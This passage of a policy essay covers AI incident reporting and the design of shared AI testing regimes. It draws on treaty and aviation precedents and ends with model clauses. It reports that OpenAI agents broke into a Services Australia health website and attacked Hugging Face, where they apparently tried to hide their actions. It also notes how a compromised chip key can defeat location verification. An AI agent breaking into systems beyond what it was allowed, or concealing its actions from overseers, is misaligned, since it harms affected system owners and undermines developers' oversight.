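The main American and European rules did not cover the incident. If they had, and if the reporting period began on 12 August, they would have required a report well before 10 September.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due by | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August | Probably not |
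| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers OpenAI, but only "critical safety incidents" trigger its deadline. These include deaths or injuries after a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Reading statistics on a health website doesn't fit the categories based on harm, and there is no public evidence that the model deceived OpenAI in this case. New York's deadline is shorter,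 but its amended law follows California's definitions closely, so it might not have covered the break-in even if it had been in force.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's five-day deadline fits a break-in better, and OpenAI has signed the code. But OpenAI had not released the model, and the affected agencies were in Australia, so the company could reasonably argue that European rules did not apply. The EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. That may be true for Europe, but the Act probably would not have covered the Medicare case.

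Even a timely report might not have helped Services Australia. Under these laws, reports go to a Californian emergency agency, a New York state office and the European Commission. None of the laws requires the developer to warn the owner of the system its model broke into. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. OpenAI could therefore have met every deadline without Australia learning of the break-in.

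*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for developers to notify their government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. An agency could then coordinate emergency containment and get the access it needed to investigate the cause. By that standard, OpenAI's notice was due on 13 August. A deadline this short would produce many incomplete reports, but Kwon concluded that incomplete reports are better than late ones.

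Australia had no comparable rule. The agent broke no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In September the prime minister's department (PM&C) began a rapid review. The review was to consider who should report incidents, to whom, and above what threshold, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*.

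The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but didn't publish the findings. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. But the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). So in November the government had promised mandatory reporting but had not imposed a duty or set a start date. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the October hearing that they would welcome such a duty.

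### The Hugging Face disclosures

OpenAI moved much faster after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report, and made its role public that month. It published the report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research published their findings.

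OpenAI may have disclosed the Hugging Face attack sooner because Hugging Face had already noticed it and told the public. OpenAI could still choose what to say about its agents, but it couldn't keep the attack secret. According to the Business Times, OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them. This suggests that OpenAI discloses sooner when somebody else already knows. But the Hugging Face attack was also far larger than the Medicare break-in, and its size alone might explain the faster disclosure.

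The legal deadlines may have applied to the Hugging Face incident. The agents tried to hide what they were doing, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). If they also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, California's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August. The EU code's five-day limit, if it applied, would have expired on 25 July. A Commission official has argued that the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes and affects the European market. The reports are confidential, so it is hard to check whether OpenAI met those dates.

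OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of models behaving in unintended ways. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, these periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August.

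But complex cases have no fixed timetable, and Tom's Hardware reports that these include incidents affecting third parties. OpenAI promises only "an initial notice as soon as possible" for them. The six reports didn't mention Australia, though OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. So the framework's firm deadlines cover the incidents that matter least to outsiders, and a case like the Medicare break-in could still take months to become public.

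According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all disclosed incidents months after they happened, so OpenAI isn't unusually slow.

### Reasons for holding back

Telling the owner of an affected system, telling a regulator and telling the public are separate steps, and a reason to delay one may not justify delaying the others. The five-part test for reasons produces different results for each.

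| Reason | May the developer delay warning the owner? | May it delay telling the public? | Does it justify a confidential report to a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched weakness | No | Yes, until the repair | Yes |
| Continuing investigation | No | Briefly | Yes, with later updates |
| Legal privilege | No | No | No, but the developer may leave out legal advice |
| Personal data | No | No, if it can remove the data | Yes |
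| Commercial harm | No | No | Only for real trade secrets |

An unpatched weakness is the best reason to withhold a report from the public, but the owner still needs to be told because they usually have to make the repair. Services Australia took its site offline on the same day it confirmed the problem. If an owner ignores the warning, the developer may have to go public anyway. OpenAI's policy on flaws it finds in other organisations' software allows for this when recipients don't respond or don't act diligently.

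A continuing investigation justifies postponing conclusions, and can justify a short public silence if, for example, police need time to find an intruder. It doesn't justify postponing the first warning, which need only give the date, the system and what the developer knows so far. Under the EU code, developers likewise send a first report, then regular updates, and a final report up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

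Legal privilege covers less than companies sometimes imply. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court explained that privilege protects what a client tells its lawyers, but the underlying facts remain open to discovery. OpenAI could use privilege to withhold its lawyers' opinion of the Medicare case, but not the date of the break-in. Lawmakers can ease companies' fear of liability by limiting penalties for those that report on time, as Australia is expected to do.

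When an incident exposes personal data, the developer should remove names and records from anything it publishes. It has less time to warn the authorities, because EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator. OpenAI couldn't have relied on protecting personal data as a reason to withhold details in Australia, since it had found no personal records in what the model accessed.

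An incident report might harm a company commercially by revealing how it trains its models or by embarrassing it before a share sale or product launch. A regulator can protect the training details by keeping that part of the report confidential. Embarrassment doesn't justify delay or secrecy, because customers and investors would be relying on a false picture of the company.

### Sharing between developers

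A developer whose agent has found a new way out of a test could help its rivals by telling them before their own agents do the same. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. Sharing through the Forum lets members warn each other without alerting attackers.

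It is unclear how well the arrangement works, because the Forum doesn't publish what members exchange. The arrangement was designed mostly for attacks on models and misuse of them, so it less obviously covers a company's own agent breaking into someone else's server. Developers outside the Forum and owners of affected systems don't automatically get the warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's published testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, called for stronger channels for sharing information between companies and governments.

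On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for much broader reporting. They want an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A registry could show whether similar failures keep happening at different companies, which is hard to see from scattered blog posts. Keeping new entries confidential at first would leave time to fix the problems.

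The scientists argue that voluntary commitments aren't enough, and the Medicare case supports them, because a voluntary registry would have had no entry for it until OpenAI chose to write one. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign and has attributed recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A registry would still be useful for such incidents, since engineers also learn from records of ordinary mistakes.

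### What made pilots report

American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach to Washington. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

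The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The programme has received more than two million reports. Accidents fall under a separate rule, which requires operators to notify federal investigators immediately.

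Anonymity would work less well for AI companies than for pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading developers, so readers of a report that an agent had broken into a national health website would quickly work out which company was involved. A closer equivalent to the pilot is the employee who notices something odd in a log. OpenAI's framework lets employees flag cases, but the company's senior staff decide what happens next. A confidential channel to a neutral outside body would let employees report an incident even if the company preferred to wait, and it would give investigators a date of discovery that the company couldn't later change.

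## Designing rules that one refusal cannot defeat

A reporting channel that bypasses a company's managers keeps working even if they would rather say nothing. Someone drafting a shared evaluation regime can write other rules that still work when one party refuses, though such rules always have drawbacks. The drafter first has to decide how many parties must join before the regime begins.

### When the regime starts

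The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, a summary by the organisation preparing to run the treaty. The drafters chose states that had nuclear weapons or might be able to build them. The treaty has 179 parties but still isn't in force after 30 years, because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

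The treaty's supporters had already bypassed one veto. India blocked the draft in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so they took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September 1996. But the treaty still couldn't enter into force without India, because the text listed India among the 44 states that had to ratify it first.

The list had a serious purpose, since few nuclear-armed governments would give up testing while a rival continued. But each state that has not ratified gives the others an excuse not to. Kommersant reports that Russia revoked its ratification to match the US position.

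The treaty has achieved a good deal anyway. Its preparatory body has over 90% of the 337 planned monitoring facilities running, and of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. The treaty isn't the only cause, because several nuclear powers had stopped testing before it existed. These voluntary halts lack the permanent, binding effect of a treaty in force, according to a conference paper published by CTBTO (2025). Late in 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Still, a drafter who expects ratification to take a long time could set up a similar preparatory body so that AI testers can start work before the agreement takes effect.

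The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a much lower threshold. It needed ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, according to UNEP's *Article 16*. It took effect as planned on 1 January 1989.

The Protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage states from staying out. Article 4 required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year, and later to stop exporting to them. A non-member could escape the import ban if it supplied data and the members found that it was following the rules anyway. The ban therefore put more pressure on states that ignored the limits than on those that followed them but declined to join. Other conditions also helped the Protocol, including that there were few producers and that industry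 could develop substitutes, so its success doesn't prove that the same clauses would work for AI.

A threshold based on consumption also has a drawback, because any state or bloc with more than a third of world consumption could have kept the Protocol from starting. If an AI regime measured the computing power that developers use to train advanced models, a two-thirds threshold would probably give the US government a veto, since so many leading developers are American. Drafters can avoid this by counting only members, but then the regime might start without any members whose models are worth testing.

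A later amendment to the Protocol, agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce another group of chemicals, set separate thresholds for entering into force and for restricting trade with outsiders. It needed only 20 parties to enter into force and passed that number in November 2017 (IISD, 2017). The trade restrictions need 70 parties and don't begin until 2033. An AI regime could likewise start with voluntary testing among a few members and postpone penalties until the group is large enough for them to matter to outsiders.

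### Who has to win the vote

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the 41-member Executive Council 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection that one member country has requested of another. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes.

A member that abstains or stays away therefore helps the inspection go ahead. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members have to oppose the inspection to stop it, so it goes ahead if nine of them abstain or stay away.

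The nuclear test ban has the opposite default. An inspection would need votes from at least 30 of its council's 51 members, cast within 96 hours of the request, according to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019). This means 22 members could prevent an inspection by not voting. Once the inspectors had sent a progress report, the default would change, and they could continue unless a majority of the council voted to stop them.

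Suppose 15 members of a 41-member council want an inspection, 12 oppose it, and 14 abstain to avoid offending either side. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead because blocking it takes 31 votes and only 12 members oppose it. If the inspection instead needed a majority of all members in favour, it would fail, with 15 of the required 21 votes. Abstaining helps the inspection proceed under the first rule and helps block it under the second, so the drafter should choose which effect abstentions will have.

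A reversed vote can also protect a rule from later cancellation. The Montreal Protocol originally scheduled a cut to 50% of 1986 levels, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. Neither a few large consumers nor many small ones could cancel it on their own.

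No voting rule can make a government ask for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that challenge inspections went unused for 25 years, even though researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. Governments may have feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that Syria's allies would retaliate. They also had other ways to investigate, so the lack of requests doesn't show that the voting rule is bad. An AI testing regime could avoid needing an accuser by testing every model of a certain kind or choosing models at random.

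A drafter also has to check every other step for a hidden veto. Since 1995, a WTO panel's ruling has taken effect unless the losing government appeals or every member agrees to reject it, so the loser can't block it just by objecting. But appointing appeal judges still requires consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until the Appellate Body had no members. A losing government can now block a ruling by appealing it, because there is no one to hear the appeal.

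### What a body may infer from silence

In trade law, a company is dumping when it sells a product abroad for less than it charges at home. A government investigating this needs the company's price records. If the company refuses to provide them, Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets the government decide using "the facts available".

Suppose a company exports a machine for €80 and won't disclose its home price, but a trade magazine lists that price as €100. The investigators could conclude that the company is dumping by €20, or 25% of the export price, and charge a duty of the same amount. If the real home price was €90, the margin was actually 12.5%, and the company would pay twice the duty it would have paid if it had disclosed the price.

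The agreement also protects the company. Investigators must say what information they need and warn the company what will happen if it doesn't answer. They must take special care when using second-hand sources, and they may not ignore imperfect records from a company that did its best. The rule is meant to fill a gap in the evidence, though the company may end up worse off than if it had cooperated.

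A testing regime could go further and assume that an untested model has the capability being tested for until someone shows otherwise. If a developer refused a test of whether its model can break into computer networks, members would assume that it can, and might allow sales only to vetted customers. Aarne and Petrie describe a more drastic version in which special chips would block all large AI computations except those known to be safe. They suggest that governments might accept this after a major incident that left them unsure how great the danger was.

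Whether such a presumption makes sense depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, H the harm from leaving a capable model without precautions, and C the cost of precautions for a model that doesn't need them. The presumption is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If p is 0.3, H must be more than 2.3 times C. That is easy to believe for help with biological weapons, but much harder to believe for minor misuse. The presumption should therefore cover only a short list of severe dangers.

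The presumption can also make refusal more informative. Suppose three out of ten models have a dangerous capability. The developers of the other seven have a reason to take the test and clear their models. If five of them do and no one else takes it, three of the five untested models are dangerous, so the chance that an untested model is dangerous rises from 30% to 60%. This works only if the test is reasonably safe for the developer. If it might expose the model's weights, developers of harmless models will refuse too.

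The main objection is that a presumption punishes legitimate secrecy. A developer that refuses because an institute's network is insecure has done nothing wrong, but it would lose customers over a capability its model might not have. Evaluators might also ask for more than they need, knowing that refusal is costly.

I think this objection justifies limiting the presumption but not abandoning it. A good reason to refuse a test doesn't make the model any safer, so precautions may still be sensible. But a developer with a good reason shouldn't also face a fine or an accusation of bad faith. The presumption should apply only to the capability the refused test would have measured, and should end once the developer provides adequate evidence in a way that protects its secrets. An independent reviewer should be able to hear confidential reasons and order a narrower test. A developer with a harmless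 model and no safe way to prove it would still lose something, so the reviewer should also be able to relax the precautions in that case.

A presumption also adds little when everyone already believes the model is dangerous. The British government would have learned nothing new by assuming that Mythos 5.1 could hack, and it would still have lacked the measurements and specific flaws that UK AISI's testers might have found.

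### Technology that reduces the need for trust

Some refusals would become unnecessary if technology could protect the secrets involved. The readiness estimates below come mostly from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), so some of the technology may have advanced since.

| Method | What it could show | What the other party must still allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential evaluation | Test results, without exposing the weights or the questions | Running the model on protected chips | Early versions expected soon, but doubtful against attacks by states |
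| Inspectors counting chips | That declared chips stay where they are | Entry to data centres | Usable immediately |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | New chips or an added processor | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Physical access and monitoring | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
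| Chips that check or enforce rules | Whether a computation followed agreed rules | Installation of the hardware | One version might take less than two years to design and test |

Confidential evaluation is the method most relevant to shared testing. The others mainly check where chips are and what developers use them for, which helps enforce limits on AI development but doesn't reveal what a finished model can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. They could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they couldn't exchange data with chips elsewhere fast enough to help train a very large model.

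A chip can report its location by measuring how long signals take to travel to servers around the world. It signs its messages with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of new chips for tampering. If inspectors test one in every 1,000 chips, they have about a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised chip if there are 1,000 of them, and over a 99% chance if there are 5,000.

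That might be enough to deter a large secret training project, which needs many chips. But a spy may need only one compromised chip to steal a model. The same hardware could therefore be good enough to enforce a treaty but not good enough for a developer to trust with its weights.

Most of these methods reduce the need for trust much more than the need for consent. In the version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal that only verifies claims, the chip's user can always decline to verify something. A version that enforces rules removes that choice, but someone must first agree to install the chips.

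Nuclear monitoring depends less on consent. The test-ban treaty's sensors detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, although North Korea had never signed the treaty. AI has no equivalent of the shock wave from an explosion. Satellite images may show a data centre, but they can't show whether a model inside can help make a weapon. Interviews and whistleblower programmes may be more useful here. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and an employee doesn't need management's permission to report that a claim is false.

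### Giving an institution a veto

A regime could also give an institution a veto over what developers do. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose this for military uses of AI research in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. Universities, funders and online repositories could block the transfer or deployment of research if there was a credible risk, for example, that it would be used in weapons without meaningful human control. In one of their examples, a university committee of eight has 30 days to decide and needs five votes for a veto. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reconsiders each veto every year.

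They argue that responsibility weakens as it passes through more actors. In their simple model, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors and α is the chance that each coordinates with the others. With their standard values of n = 6 and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. They set it to 100% when there is a veto, so the model assumes that vetoes work and can't be evidence that they do.

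Sahoo and colleagues' main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. I don't think the analogy holds. The agency can decline to certify that a state is complying, but it can't stop that state from enriching uranium. It can only refer violations to the UN Security Council, where five states have a formal veto. Sahoo and colleagues call the consequences of a violation automatic, but they also acknowledge that powerful states can shield themselves and their allies, and that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Uranium is also much easier to track than an AI model, which anyone with access to the files can copy.

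The IAEA is a better precedent for the presumption about untested models than for a veto, since a missing certificate can have consequences even when the inspector has no power to stop anything. Sahoo and colleagues' comparison with medical research is a more convincing precedent for a veto. In the United States, an ethics board must approve most federally funded research on people before it begins, and an institution without a working board can lose its funding.

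*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar veto for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. That could work inside a project with one chain of command. Competing companies in several countries would first have to accept the board, or their governments would have to impose it.

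Giving a board a veto over releases would make refusing a test much less attractive, because a developer that refused might not get approval. But the board could then hold everyone up too. The safeguards Sahoo and colleagues suggest, such as narrow triggers, written reasons, appeals and expiry dates, would help. The rules would also have to specify what happens if the board misses its deadline. If silence means approval, developers can overwhelm the board with applications, and if it means rejection, the board can block a model without giving a reason.

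### Clauses for an invented regime

A hypothetical regime covers six states and five developers. Developer A accounts for 40% of the computing power used to train advanced models, B for 25%, C for 15%, and D and E for 10% each. A and B are based in State 1, C in State 2, D in State 3 and E in State 4. States 5 and 6 have testing institutes but no leading developers. The drafter might propose the following clauses.

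1. Entry: The regime starts once four states and three developers have joined, if those developers account for at least 30% of the computing power. No particular party has to be among them.
2. Refusal with reasons: Member developers provide each new advanced model for the agreed tests 30 working days before release. A party that refuses a test has three working days to say in writing what harm it fears and what arrangement it would accept. A state that asks or orders a developer to refuse must do the same. A refusal without reasons lapses.
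3. Review: Three reviewers, drawn by lot from a standing list, rule on the reasons within seven working days and may see secret evidence. Their ruling stands unless every state outside the dispute votes to reject it. Reviewers stay on the list until their successors take over.
4. Substitute evidence: The refusing party may offer tests on the developer's premises, tests through a restricted connection, or another institute's results for the same version of the model. The evaluator accepts the offer unless it can name an important question that would remain unanswered. Its report describes the access it received.
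5. Consequences: If adequate evidence is still missing at release, member states treat the model as having the capability in question and apply the precautions they have agreed for such models. This also covers outsiders' models on sale in member states. The reviewers may relax the precautions if the refusal was justified. Everyone continues to receive incident warnings.
6. Exit: A party may leave after six months' notice and a written explanation, but must first complete any tests already due. The regime continues for the others. If it falls below the entry threshold, the remaining members meet to decide whether to go on.

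Raising the entry clause's threshold above 30% would create vetoes. At two-thirds, A could stop the regime alone, because the other four developers have only 60% between them. At one-half, State 1 could stop it by keeping out both A and B, which would leave 35%. At 30%, the other five states can start the regime with C, D and E, though it may miss the most capable models. No single refusal can stop the regime from starting, but it won't start if State 1 keeps out A and B and one of the other three developers also refuses.

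The deadlines also have to leave enough time for testing. Three days for reasons and seven for review leave 20 of the 30 working days, in line with the AEF-1 standard. Developers would probably object to handing over a model six weeks before release, but with a shorter period, a refusing party could use up most of the testing time by disputing the request.

I left the Chemical Weapons Convention's three-quarters vote out of the review clause because that threshold works badly in a small group. In a group of six states, three-quarters is 4.5, so rejecting a ruling would take five votes. If two states were in dispute and couldn't vote, only four votes would remain, and the group couldn't overturn any ruling, even an absurd one.

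The consequences apply to outsiders because developers would otherwise have a good reason not to join. As under the Montreal Protocol, an outsider could avoid the precautions by supplying equivalent evidence. Each state would need a domestic law to restrict sales, as the EU already has. The regime would also need a penalty for abusive requests. The nuclear test-ban treaty, for example, would let its council charge a state for preparing an inspection it requested frivolously and suspend its right to request more. The exit clause borrows that treaty's requirements of six months' notice and an explanation, which *30 years later* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) describes.

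Now suppose everyone has joined, and State 1 asks A not to give its new model to State 5's institute. State 1 must give its reasons in writing, so State 5 knows within three days which government to talk to. State 1 says that the institute's computers are insecure. The reviewers agree, but find that a test on A's premises would solve the problem. If State 1 still refuses, State 5 can't force it to allow the test and won't learn before release what the model can do. Buyers in the member states will face restrictions in the meantime, and A will have a commercial reason to press its own government to accept the test.
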